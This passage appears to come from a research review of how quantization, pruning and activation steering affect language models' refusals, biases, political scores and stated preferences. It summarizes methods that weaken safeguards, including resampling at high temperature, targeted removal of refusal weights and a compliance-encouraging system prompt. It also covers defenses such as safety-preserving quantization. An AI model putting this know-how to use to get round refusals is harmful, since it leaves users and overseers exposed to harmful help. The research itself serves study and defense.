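### Refusals and sampling temperature

Results on refusals appear to conflict. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at 16 bits, 8 bits (with GPTQ) and 4 bits (with AWQ), each at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Six other models judged about 322,000 responses to attempts to get harmful help. For seven of the nine, these attempts succeeded no more often on the 4-bit copy than on the original. The clearest exception was SmolLM3 3B, which already had the weakest defenses. Attacks on it succeeded 18.5% of the time before 4-bit quantization and 36.0% afterward.

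Temperature made more difference than quantization. Repeating a request at a higher temperature often changed the decisions of the more vulnerable models. The rate of these changes reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where the average success rate of attacks moved only modestly. Combining quantization with high temperature usually did no more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

Temperature has this effect because the program divides every score by the temperature *T* before turning the scores into probabilities. With two options and a decision margin of *m*, the higher-scoring option has probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*m*/*T*)). If refusing leads by a margin of 1, the model complies 27% of the time at temperature 1, 12% at temperature 0.5, and never at temperature 0, although the scores are the same in all three cases. A higher temperature makes a model depart from its first choice more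 often without changing what that choice is, so the effect is better described as randomness than as a changed disposition. The practical risk is still real, because users can ask again. A request that succeeds 5% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 40% of the time.

Other measurements mostly agree. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that the rate of flips between refusing and complying in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Average compliance across four models was lowest at temperature 1, possibly because the text had become less coherent. But a lower temperature isn't always safer. In an example from *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Llama 2 7B refused a harmful request at its default temperature of 0.9 and complied at 0.7.

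Temperature also matters less once rounding has badly damaged a model. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* studies models that stop refusing some requests when their stored activations are reduced to 4 or 2 bits. Random sampling at temperature 0.6 changed the share of lost refusals by less than five percentage points compared with greedy decoding, probably because complying had become clearly the most likely response.

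### Large losses that quality checks missed

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, reports much worse results than Prasad and Pal. The study covers 45 quantized copies and six baselines, all of models with at most about 7 billion weights. Kadadekar scored the quality of each copy's ordinary answers, mainly by similarity to reference texts, and its refusals of harmful requests.

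In ten of the copies, refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while quality held steady or improved. Seven of the ten were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, and the other three were GGUF copies at 2 or 3 bits. Refusals fell most in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, dropping 61.8 points under AWQ and 68.2 under GPTQ. Its quality score rose by more than 8 points in both cases.

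These numbers depend on how a study counts refusals. Kadadekar used both a program that looks for typical phrases and an AI judge, and their results differed by 65 points on one copy of Mistral 7B. By the judge's count, the largest change in any GPTQ copy was 51 points, not 68. One GGUF copy is on the list of ten for a loss of 13.6 points, but by the judge's count no copy in that format changed by more than 8.2 points, which is below the study's ten-point threshold. The worst copies began their refusals in more varied ways, and the phrase-matching program would tend to miss unusual ones. Even so, the losses of more than 50 points in the judge's results are far too large to be a counting problem.

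Kadadekar then looked inside 17 of the models and copies for a warning sign, and mostly failed to find one. The activation direction associated with refusal had barely turned in any quantized copy (the cosine similarity stayed above 0.97, where 1 means no change), whether or not the copy had lost refusals. The two groups also didn't differ in how uncertain the models were about their first word or in how accurate their confidence was. Neurons that responded very differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of the copies that still refused.

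The wording of refusals was a better guide. Kadadekar combined four features into a screening index: the frequency of the most common opening, the number of unique openings, the overall variety of openings, and the length of the refusals. The index flagged all ten bad copies and put 23 of the 45 copies in a low-risk group. The change in unique openings alone caught nine of the ten. However, Kadadekar chose the features and set the cutoff on the same 45 copies, so the index may do worse on new ones. It also has limited use as a shortcut, because a tester has to send the copy harmful requests to collect refusals and could count them at the same time.

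### Is the shift more than noise?

None of the studies above can show whether rounding in particular makes a model stop refusing a request, or whether any disturbance of the same size would. Kaya tested this directly on three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, and fixed the main tests in advance but recorded them only in a private repository.

The 8-bit copies gave a baseline for how much a model's replies can change without becoming more harmful overall. In one test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. The 8-bit copies wrote different text from the original for most requests, and the judge's verdict changed for 3% to 10% of them. But the verdicts changed in both directions, and the overall rate of harmful replies didn't change significantly.

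At 4 bits, two models shifted in opposite directions. Qwen2.5 3B carried on with the harmful reply 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Llama 3.2 3B didn't shift in that test, but when it could start its own reply, it complied with fewer of the 400 prompts written to get around its safeguards, 34.8% at 4 bits compared with 45.0% at full precision. The verdict changed on 67 of those prompts, with 54 going from complying to not complying and 13 going the other way, a split very unlikely to occur by chance. Qwen3 4B showed no significant shift in either test.

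The 4-bit Llama also refused harmless requests that resembled such attacks 5.7 points more often, while it refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as before, so it had not become better at judging harm. General damage does not explain the change, because Llama's ability to predict ordinary text declined the least among the three models.

To find out what caused the shifts, Kaya calculated the exact rounding error for every weight by subtracting the original weights from the rounded ones. Kaya then built full-precision models with errors of the same size arranged differently, either by shuffling the true errors within each group of 64 weights or by replacing them with random noise. Across six such models for each shift, the average change was close to zero (+0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama). Reversing the sign of the true error appeared to reverse the shift, although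 neither reversal was statistically significant by itself. Scaling the true error up or down changed the behavior roughly in proportion. At half its normal size, the error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant but had almost no effect on how well the model predicted text.

So the shifts are real properties of particular copies, but they don't show that rounding itself favors refusing or complying. Almost any small enough fixed change to the weights will have an effect that is roughly proportional to its size and reverses when the change's sign is flipped. Single random disturbances also moved Llama by as much as 7.3 points one way and 6.5 the other, so the true rounding error may just be an unusually influential disturbance of the same kind. The outcome also depended on the quantization method. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's, and the GGUF format Q4_K_M produced neither.

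This helps explain why Hua and colleagues found effects centered on zero across 50 copies, while Kadadekar found copies that had lost most of their refusals. A person who downloads one copy gets that copy's error, even if the errors average out across many copies.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Size of models (billions of weights) | Precision | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
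| Hua and colleagues | 0.5–14 | 8 and 4 bits | Biased answers | Many flips, no common direction |
| Rath and Maliakkal | 3.8–7 | 8 to 3 bits | "Unknown" and stereotyped answers | Fewer "unknown" answers, mainly at 3 bits |
| Prasad and Pal | One model of 3; other sizes vary | 8 and 4 bits | Success of attacks | No worse at 4 bits in seven of nine models |
| Kadadekar | 1–7 | 8 to 2 bits | Refusals and quality | Ten copies with large hidden losses |
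| Kaya | 3–4 | 8 and 4 bits | Compliance with harmful requests | One shift each way, one model unchanged |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in precision. Most of the new stereotyped answers that Rath and Maliakkal report appeared at 3 bits, and results at 3 bits are weak evidence about the commonly used 4-bit copies. At 8 bits, the studies that tested weight rounding separately found little or no net shift.

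The strength of the original model's safeguards probably matters more than its size, because a model that favors refusing by a wide margin can tolerate more rounding error. Prasad and Pal saw the clearest damage in the model that was already easiest to attack, and Kadadekar saw the largest losses in a model with 1 billion weights. But size alone doesn't guarantee safety. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, which examined rounding of stored activations instead of weights, covered 11 models with up to 72 billion weights and found no precision that was safe for all of them.

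The format matters too, though researchers can't rank the formats by safety. Prasad and Pal found 4-bit AWQ mostly harmless, but refusal rates fell by 16 to 62 points in three of Kadadekar's five AWQ copies, without a matching loss of quality. Kaya reports that an earlier audit of 66 quantized copies, by Kharinaev and colleagues, found no method consistently the safest. Quantization can also produce a faulty copy. Kaya excluded a GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5 3B because it was badly broken, although the same procedure worked on Llama.

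Judges add their own errors. Kaya read 800 replies and labeled 38.3% of Qwen's as harmful, compared with the AI judge's 21.1%. Most of the difference came from replies that had started to comply when they reached the length limit. With Kaya's labels, the 4-bit shift in Qwen was 19.4 points instead of 6.2, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33 points. The shift was in the same direction with both sets of labels, but its size remains very uncertain.

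Finally, the studies measure different things, and nothing guarantees that a copy with fewer refusals will also give more stereotyped answers.

### Politics and personality

Refusals and stereotypes are only indirect evidence about values. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct political test in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision. For each model and precision, they sampled 300 combinations of language (14 in all), wording, answer format and other details. They read the probability of each answer directly, so random word choice did not affect the results.

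Among the factors compared in the four largest models, precision had the smallest effect on the scores. There was enough data to detect even tiny effects, but the effect of precision on Qwen3 32B's social score narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Changing the wording of the instructions or the language of the questions is likely to move a model's political score more than quantizing the model.

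A steady score doesn't prove that a model's answers stayed the same, because opposite changes can cancel out. Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 random sets of answers to the test's website and worked out the hidden scoring formula. Eighteen of the 62 statements count toward the economic score, 43 count toward the social score, and one counts toward neither. Random answers average out to the exact center, so a copy damaged badly enough to answer at random would look moderate. A model that always chose the first option in the standard order would score 4.36 points toward the authoritarian end. Debevc and colleagues cancel out this effect by reversing the order of the options and of their labels.

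Kamal and colleagues also ran their political tests on Llama 3.2 1B with and without 4-bit quantization, and their main findings held for both versions. This makes it less likely that quantization caused those findings, but it doesn't show how much quantization changed the scores.

Personality questionnaires give similar results. In *When Personality Meets Quantization*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 types by four pairs of letters. Each model took it at 16 bits, in two 4-bit versions and in one 2-bit version. Thirteen of the 18 quantized copies kept the type of their original. The other five changed only in the letter that separates "thinking" (deciding by logic and principle) from "feeling" (deciding by values and effects on people). Four of the five switched to "feeling", but three of those were copies of the same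 model, so this gives no reason to infer a general trend.

A type is also a blunt measure, because whether it changes depends on how close the model was to the border between two letters as well as how far it shifted. In another part of the study, Fu and colleagues asked models to play a given personality, and the 2-bit copies gave less consistent results.

None of these studies compared a model's full ranking of outcomes, such as lives saved against money received, before and after quantization. *Utility Engineering* shows that methods for doing this exist, and they would reveal more about moral values than a political score or a refusal rate.

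### Protecting the weights that matter

If refusing or abstaining depends mostly on a few weights, a program could round those less coarsely. AWQ already protects some weights, but it selects them by their effect on sample text. Hua and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the sample text for some of their AWQ copies, and such articles would rarely make a model refuse. This may be one reason AWQ can preserve the quality of ordinary answers but still lose refusals, as it did in three of Kadadekar's copies.

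Extra precision alone is not a reliable fix. Kaya made one copy of Qwen with smaller groups and another that kept some weights at 6 bits, and both still continued harmful replies more often than the original, by 4.1 and 8.0 points respectively. A more targeted approach, which Rath and Maliakkal suggest but did not test, is to find the weights responsible for saying "unknown" and keep those at full precision. Kadadekar found that safety-related neurons take on extra rounding error, so they are possible candidates for protection. However, those neurons took on just as much error in copies that still refused, so protecting them might not help the copies that stopped refusing.

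Other methods change what the quantization program is designed to preserve. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for lost alignment, and *Q-realign* combines rounding with a small amount of renewed alignment training. *Q-resafe* repairs the quantized model afterward. Such methods could also help defend against people who deliberately use quantization to make a model misbehave. Rath and Maliakkal doubt that a general safety repair would also restore a model's tendency to answer "unknown". They propose simulating the rounding errors during alignment training so that the model learns behavior that survives compression.

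## Does removing parts of a model change its dispositions?

Removing parts of a model can make it refuse more or fewer harmful requests, depending on which parts are removed. The evidence that this can change a model's values is weaker. Researchers have found neurons that affect how strongly a model expresses a value or a personality trait, but most of their experiments don't show whether the model's values changed or its understanding was damaged.

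### How pruning works

A pruning program scores a model's weights, neurons or layers for importance and removes the ones with the lowest scores.

Wanda, a common method for pruning single weights, runs sample text through the model and scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the overall size of its input activations. A large weight can still get a low score if its activations are tiny, because it then adds little to the layer's output. The pruning program sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. To remove a whole neuron, it combines the scores of the weights attached to that neuron.

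A method called Block Influence chooses which layers to remove by scoring each one as one minus the cosine similarity between the activations that enter it and those that leave it. A layer that barely changes the direction of the activations, with a similarity of 0.98, scores only 0.02 and is among the first removed.

Developers often briefly retrain a model after pruning it, which is called healing. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) healed their pruned models on about a million tokens of requests and the original model's answers. Healing adjusts the remaining weights to match examples, so a healed model's behavior depends on those examples as well as on what was removed. Only results from before healing show the effect of the removal alone.

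### Weights that matter only for rare requests

A weight's importance score depends on the sample text used to compute it. For example, weight A might affect the output slightly on every text, while weight B has almost no effect until someone makes a harmful request.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Typical activation on ordinary text | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Score on ordinary text | 0.30 | 0.04 |
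| Typical activation on harmful requests | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Score on harmful requests | 0.30 | 1.60 |

A program that uses ordinary text to decide what to prune would remove B first. On a harmful request, however, removing B changes the layer's output by 1.6, more than five times as much as removing A. If B helps to produce refusals, the pruned copy could do well on every ordinary test and still refuse less often.

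Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, tested a remedy on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They started from Probe Pruning, which chooses what to skip while the model is running by combining scores from a quick trial run on the current requests with stored scores from general web text. Their version also compares the activations with those for harmful and harmless prompts. If they look more like those for harmful prompts, it keeps the channels (groups of weights that multiply the same activation) that are most active on such prompts.

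With 30% of the channels removed, all three models refused more often under the new method than under Probe Pruning. In the model that gained most, the refusal rate was 57% under the new method, 38% under Probe Pruning and 32% with random removal. Probe Pruning preserved refusal only slightly better than random removal, so its scores give refusal little protection but don't specifically mark it for removal.

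Patel and colleagues also measured how toxic the answers were. Toxicity rose at first under ordinary Probe Pruning, then fell as it removed more of the model. They suggest the later fall may come from damaged language, since flat and incoherent text gets low toxicity scores. Anyone who looked only at toxicity could mistake a badly broken copy for a safe one.

### Fewer refusals after losing layers

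Dhoka and colleagues removed whole layers from four small models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B each lost two of their 16 layers, SmolLM2 1.7B lost four of 24, and Qwen2.5 1.5B lost seven of 28. The original models refused 66% to 97% of 100 unsafe prompts, while the pruned copies, before any healing, refused 29% to 51%.

Other abilities declined even more. The pruned copies kept at most 7% of their original scores on mathematics and at most 5% on function calling (writing correct commands for other software). Removing just one layer from Llama cut its mathematics score to 35% of the original, although the model kept at least three quarters of every other score. The loss of refusals is therefore weak evidence of a changed value, because it came with severe general damage.

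The pruned copies also became worse at telling unsafe prompts from harmless ones. Dhoka and colleagues report a balanced score, which averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. This score equals 0.5 plus half the gap between the two refusal rates, so a model that treats all prompts alike scores 0.5. The unpruned Qwen refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones, a gap of 46 percentage points. Its balanced score after pruning implies a gap of about 17 points. Across the four models, the gap shrank to between 29% and 64% of its original size. This fits damaged judgment better than a new preference for helping with harm, though the gap can also shrink because a model refuses less often overall.

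Part of the measured drop could also come from the scoring. The program counted an answer as a refusal if one of 27 phrases appeared near the beginning. Nobody checked whether the other answers were harmful, so some of those counted as compliant may have been useless. The program's labels matched a human reader's on 92% of a sample of 240 responses, so miscounting can't explain most of the drop.

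Removing layers reduced refusals even though a sixth of the examples used to score the layers came from a set that mixed harmful requests with harmless ones. Perhaps this happened because the score averages over all the examples and deleting a whole layer also removes the useful weights inside it.

After healing, refusal rates depended on the examples used. When a sixth of the healing data came from the set with harmful requests, Qwen again refused harmless prompts about as often as it had originally (59% of them after a million tokens, and 52% after 4.48 million). When an automated planner chose the data and left that set out, Qwen refused only 6% of harmless prompts but also only 50% of unsafe ones. SmolLM2 refused 75% of unsafe and 21% of harmless prompts after evenly mixed healing, compared with 43% and 8% after one version of planned healing. Two copies missing the same layers can therefore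 end up with very different dispositions, depending on the data used to heal them.

### More refusals after losing chosen weights

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, used pruning to make models safer. They adapted Wanda to find weights that contributed more to a model's unsafe answers than to its safe ones, and removed about 3% of the weights in Mistral 7B. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, and the share of unsafe answers fell from 22.8% to 1.2%.

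The pruned model also refused 46.0% of harmless prompts, up from 22.7%, and its score for general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. Refusals rose by 37.5 points for harmful prompts and 23.3 points for harmless ones, so some but not all of the improvement came from a general tendency to refuse more. In two larger Mistral models, refusals of harmless prompts rose by only about 8 points, and unsafe answers fell to around 4%.

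The choice of weights mattered more than the number removed. Si and colleagues also tried removing 3% of the weights in a single uniform pass, without the step-by-step search used for the main result. Unsafe answers fell only to 11.2%, and the usefulness score dropped sharply to 2.70.

These results and those of Dhoka and colleagues come from different models, tests and kinds of removal, so their effect sizes aren't comparable. Together they show that pruning doesn't always weaken refusal. The effect depends on what the program removes, and a program that selects parts without regard to refusal may weaken or strengthen it.

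However, the safety result is a poor guide to accidental effects, because Si and colleagues used examples of safe and unsafe answers to choose which weights to remove. Their search kept the versions of the model that handled those examples best. This comes close to alignment training, even though it only set weights to zero.

### Where refusal is located

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the activations for each word separately. Most studies of "neurons" in language models are about units in the MLPs.

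Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for the weights responsible for refusal. They took pairs of models with the same design, one with safety training and one without, and copied selected weights from the first into the second. Their largest test used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. Copying all the MLP weights restored 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights restored only eight.

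This suggests refusal depends mainly on the MLPs, but they hold most of the weights in models of this design, so their size may explain some of the effect. Between 31 and 39 of the 100 refusals came back under neither transplant, depending on how many came back under both. Those refusals probably need both parts together.

Within the MLPs, Zong and colleagues found the strongest effect in layers 8 to 11 of a 28-layer model. But those four layers restored only 13 refusals, and the other groups of four restored between 4 and 11 each. The effects also weren't additive. Six of the seven groups together restored 64 refusals, and adding the last one lowered the total to 61. Refusal therefore seems to depend most on the middle layers, but not only on them. Results from the second pair of models also pointed to layers 8 to 11, but no single group restored more than 2 refusals out of 30.

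Along with the wanted refusals, the model with all the transplanted MLP weights refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, while the model with the transplanted attention weights refused two.

Si and colleagues found a different pattern when they looked for the sources of unsafe answers. In Mistral 7B, 18 of the 27 components they pruned were the output stages of attention, and the other nine were in MLPs. Both results can be right, because the weights that help a model write a harmful answer may differ from those that help it refuse.

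### Spreading refusal through the network

Small, targeted removals can disable a model's refusals while leaving its general abilities largely intact. In response, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tried to make refusal depend on more of the network. They retrained four models to prefer safe answers while temporarily switching off the neurons that mattered most for refusal, a few more at each stage, so the rest of the model had to learn to refuse without them. At the end, they switched the neurons back on.

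They then repeated a targeted removal on the retrained models and rated their answers to 313 harmful prompts from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (specific, convincing help). The removal had five stages, and the table uses the most harmful answer to each prompt.

| Model | Harmfulness after removal, original model | Harmfulness after removal, retrained model | Harmless prompts refused, before and after retraining |
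|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 2%, 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 5%, 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 4%, 4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 3%, 1% |

The retrained models also resisted a second kind of targeted removal better, although it was not used in training. Two of them were only partly protected, as harmfulness fell from 0.79 to 0.37 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.89 to 0.44 in Qwen3 4B. The low rates of unwanted refusal may be slight underestimates, because the training data included other prompts from the same test set.

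So a disposition's resistance to damage depends partly on how a model learned it. Two models could refuse equally often and still differ greatly in how much of each can be removed before it stops refusing. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko designed their method against deliberate attacks, but the same redundancy might also help refusal survive ordinary pruning.

### Is refusal a value?

Refusal is a response to one kind of request, so it is much narrower than a value. A model could refuse to explain how to make a poison because it values the victim's life above the user's wishes, or because alignment training taught it a standard reply to such requests. Pruning could remove that reply without changing how the model ranks the victim's life against the user's wishes.

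Several results suggest that refusal is at least partly separate from recognizing harm. The most direct evidence is Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have different directions in the activations. Si and colleagues found that their pruned model predicted the words of unsafe prompts almost exactly as well as the original did, but in its answers the openings of harmful replies became less likely and phrases of refusal more likely. They conclude that pruning preserved the model's understanding of the prompts, which is plausible, although a model could predict a prompt's words without recognizing the harm in it.

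*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar control, found by comparing the activations of models that expressed a value without being told to with those of models instructed to express it. The instruction added a component that was much the same for ten different values, so it seemed to concern following instructions in general. Strengthening this component also weakened refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers, using a system prompt that encouraged compliance, from 13.3% to 97.2%. The same component made models better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translation. A single control can apparently affect both obedience on harmless tasks and refusal of harmful ones, without representing any particular value.

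If a pruned model refuses less often, that is therefore better evidence of weaker control than of changed values, unless its judgments of harm or its preferences among outcomes have also changed.

### Neurons tied to values

In *Following the Whispers of Values*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked directly for twelve values promoted in China, including patriotism, equality and the rule of law, in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They fed the models stories about each value, looked for neurons that were active mainly for one value, and set those neurons to zero. In 200 new dilemmas per value, each model then rated its support for an action that upheld the value and one that violated it.

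Turning off the neurons associated with a value often reduced support for that value the most. The main control compared this drop with those for the other eleven values, which makes uniform damage an unlikely explanation. But Hu and colleagues counted a match when the intended value was among the four largest drops, which would happen by chance a third of the time. The neurons might also encode a topic's vocabulary instead of a preference. A model that is less able to process the concept of patriotism may support the patriotic option less because it can no longer identify what makes that option patriotic.

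Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, argue that simply switching neurons off makes little sense for values, because a value has an opposite. They looked for neurons that were more active when a prompt described a value than when it described the opposite, and vice versa. They amplified one group and suppressed the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 0.4% of neurons qualified. Editing 10 to 50 of them raised an AI judge's rating of how strongly the model's answers expressed the value, while editing the same number of random neurons made no substantial difference.

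The random control shows that the choice of neurons mattered, but it doesn't show that those neurons hold the model's own values. To find them, Su and colleagues told the model to forget who it was and immerse itself in the value described, so the neurons may help the model play a part. The researchers also acknowledge that their evaluation neglected fluency, factual accuracy and reasoning.

Han and colleagues addressed the problem of role-play by comparing values that models expressed with and without being instructed to. Some neurons contributed in both conditions, and amplifying these often strengthened the value more than amplifying neurons specific to one condition. Neurons specific to the instructed condition tended to respond to obvious keywords, such as "warning" or "threat" for security. Neurons specific to the uninstructed condition responded to context, such as a person's effort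 to overcome setbacks for achievement. Experiments that name a value in the prompt therefore probably find both neurons for the value and neurons that respond to keywords.

### Neurons tied to personality traits

Personality studies have a similar difficulty. *DPN-LE* (2026) reports an attempt to edit traits by selecting about 0.5% of the MLP neurons in each layer. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, show why a change inside a model may not carry over to its behavior. They gave models 60 statements from a questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, and asked them to name the trait each one described. They then set the neurons selective for one trait to high values and those selective for another to low values.

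For some traits, the intervention made a simple classifier reading the model's activations switch to the intended trait more than 80% of the time. The model's own answers shifted less, by about 50% at best, even though the intervention covered 30% of the neurons. They also often moved to the wrong trait. Changing a single layer had almost no effect on the answers. The experiment tested how the model classifies descriptions of personality, not how extraverted or agreeable the model is.

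Better controls are available. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) examines "keystone" neurons, a small set whose removal makes a model's performance collapse. For comparison, the experiments also removed equal numbers of random neurons from the same kind of component, and equal numbers of neurons with unusually large weights. Neither caused the same collapse. Another test removed increasing numbers of random neurons to find how many would do comparable damage. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) also uses random controls, in this case to study language. Disabling 1.1% of neurons changed the grammatical type of the next word 41.2% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for random neurons.

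Removing a handful of keystone neurons can wreck a model, so a large change in its answers after a small removal doesn't prove that the removed neurons held a value. A convincing experiment would need to remove random neurons from the same components for comparison, and check the altered copy's abilities and understanding.

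## Can adding a vector during a run change a model's preferences?

Adding a vector to a model's activations can change its stated preferences among tasks, how much money it gives away and how often it cheats. Researchers build a steering vector from examples of the trait they want to strengthen, so they can usually predict which way the behavior will move, unlike with rounding errors. It is harder to tell whether the model's values have changed. In some of the clearest experiments, the vector seems to raise the model's evaluation of one option without changing the criteria it uses.

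### How steering works

To make a steering vector, researchers run two sets of texts through the model, one showing a trait and one showing its absence or opposite. They average the activations at a chosen layer over each set, then subtract the second average from the first. Anything the two sets share, such as ordinary grammar, mostly cancels out. Researchers often call the result a persona vector if it represents a character trait, such as altruism, and an emotion vector if it represents an emotion.

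During a run, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the activations for each word it is steering:

new activation = old activation + strength × typical size × direction

The direction is the steering vector scaled to a length of 1, and the typical size is the average length of the activations at that layer. A strength of 0.5 therefore adds a vector half that long. A negative strength pushes the model away from the trait.

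Suppose a layer's activations consisted of only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) for cheerful texts and (1, 5) for gloomy ones. The difference, (3, −4), has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, −0.8). If the typical activation size is 10, a strength of 0.2 adds 2 times the direction, or (1.2, −1.6), and an activation of (6, 8) becomes (7.2, 6.4). Real activations are much longer lists. The four models steered in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) have 3,584 or 4,096 numbers per word at each layer.

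As with small changes to the weights, a small push changes the decision margin roughly in proportion to its strength. If an answer trails by a margin of 2, and each 0.1 of strength closes the gap by 1, a strength of 0.2 produces a tie and 0.3 puts it ahead. *Why Steering Works* (2026) adds that the effect depends on how closely the added vector lines up with the direction that separates the two preferences inside the model, so a vector at right angles to that direction has no effect. Its account also includes a decay term, because steering works less well once it pushes activations outside their normal range. In most settings, curves of this form explained more than 95% of the variation in the measured preferences.

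### When the strength is too high

Very strong steering damages the text itself. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) saw answers become repetitive and grandiose, switch between English and Chinese, and give reasons that didn't match the final choice.

Milder damage is harder to notice. Raj steered models with 7 or 8 billion weights toward and away from seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In each case, Raj looked for the strength that changed multiple-choice answers most while keeping losses on three ability tests within a fixed limit, then checked that strength on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, Raj found no useful strength in 32 of 56 cases, and nine of the other 24 passed the check on new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 passed. Some failures at the stricter limit may be due to the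 small number of test questions rather than real damage.

Passing those tests didn't guarantee that other abilities were preserved. At the strengths chosen under the three-point limit, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

The changes in multiple-choice answers didn't always carry over to free text either. An AI judge, which did not know which answers came from steered models, rated sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 4. The average moved in the intended direction, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with steering away from sycophancy and 2.77 with steering toward it. But the score for made-up information rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever direction Raj steered. General disruption is the most likely explanation, since steering in opposite directions had the same effect.

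### Emotion vectors and stated preferences

The most prominent attempt to steer a model's preferences came from Anthropic's April 2026 paper *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a particular emotion, with 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. Each emotion's vector was the average activation on its stories minus the average across all the emotions. They also removed the patterns that vary most in emotionally neutral conversations, since those probably have nothing to do with emotion.

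They then wrote 64 activities and asked the model which of two it preferred, covering all 4,032 ordered pairs so that each activity appeared in both positions. They calculated Elo scores from the answers. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

Sofroniew and colleagues steered half of the activities by adding a vector, at a strength of 0.5, only at the words describing them. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. By the Elo formula, if a steered and an unsteered activity had been equally preferred, the model would now choose the steered one about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" vector. The true effect may be larger, because Elo scores usually keep a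 constant average. If these did, the unsteered half must have moved by the same amount in the opposite direction.

General disruption can't easily explain this result. Before steering, the researchers measured how active each emotion vector was while the model read about activities it liked or disliked. Across the 35 emotions tested, this measurement closely predicted how far and in which direction steering would move the scores (the correlation was 0.85).

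The shifts were large enough to decide close choices but not to overturn the model's broad order of preferences. If helping with fraud gained 212 points, its score would be 795, and the model would still choose formatting data over it about 97% of the time. If the gap closed by twice as much, the model would still choose formatting data 89% of the time. These are only stated preferences, because the model never had to carry out the activity it chose. Zhou and Ackerman's essay competition showed that such rankings can have little effect on how well a model works.

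### Did the values change, or the appraisal?

The vector was present only at the words for one option, so it may have changed only the model's estimate of how good that option was. Diners who see "delicious" next to the soup on a menu may order it more often, but their taste in food hasn't changed.

Steering equally on both options would be one way to distinguish a change in the model's preferences from an effect that makes everything look better. The general effect would add about the same amount to each option and cancel out in the comparison, but a change in preferences could still reorder them.

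The best evidence for the appraisal reading comes from *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026), where "valence" means how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Berg and Kaiser gave seven open models two meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and had each model write six short passages about being in each zone, with no steering. They then ran the same text through the model again, adding a positive or negative vector only during the passages about one zone. After switching the steering off, they asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

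Five of the seven models favored the zone more as the steering became more positive, even though the text was identical in all conditions. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed, so the models weren't just naming whichever zone had been steered. Most models could still repeat the first passage accurately, which suggests that the steering hadn't garbled their memory of it. The effect must have come from the activations that a model stores from earlier words. Removing the vector therefore doesn't immediately undo its effect, because those stored activations can influence the rest of the conversation.

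In a further test on three models, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones instead of the model. Steering during Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits had, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08. In a related test, steering also changed the models' predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone, by at least as much as it changed their own choices. The vector seems to have made the model represent the zone itself as good or bad for anyone who might go there. This fits a changed appraisal of the zone better than a change in the model's own tastes, although a model might also use its own tastes to guess what a stranger would like.

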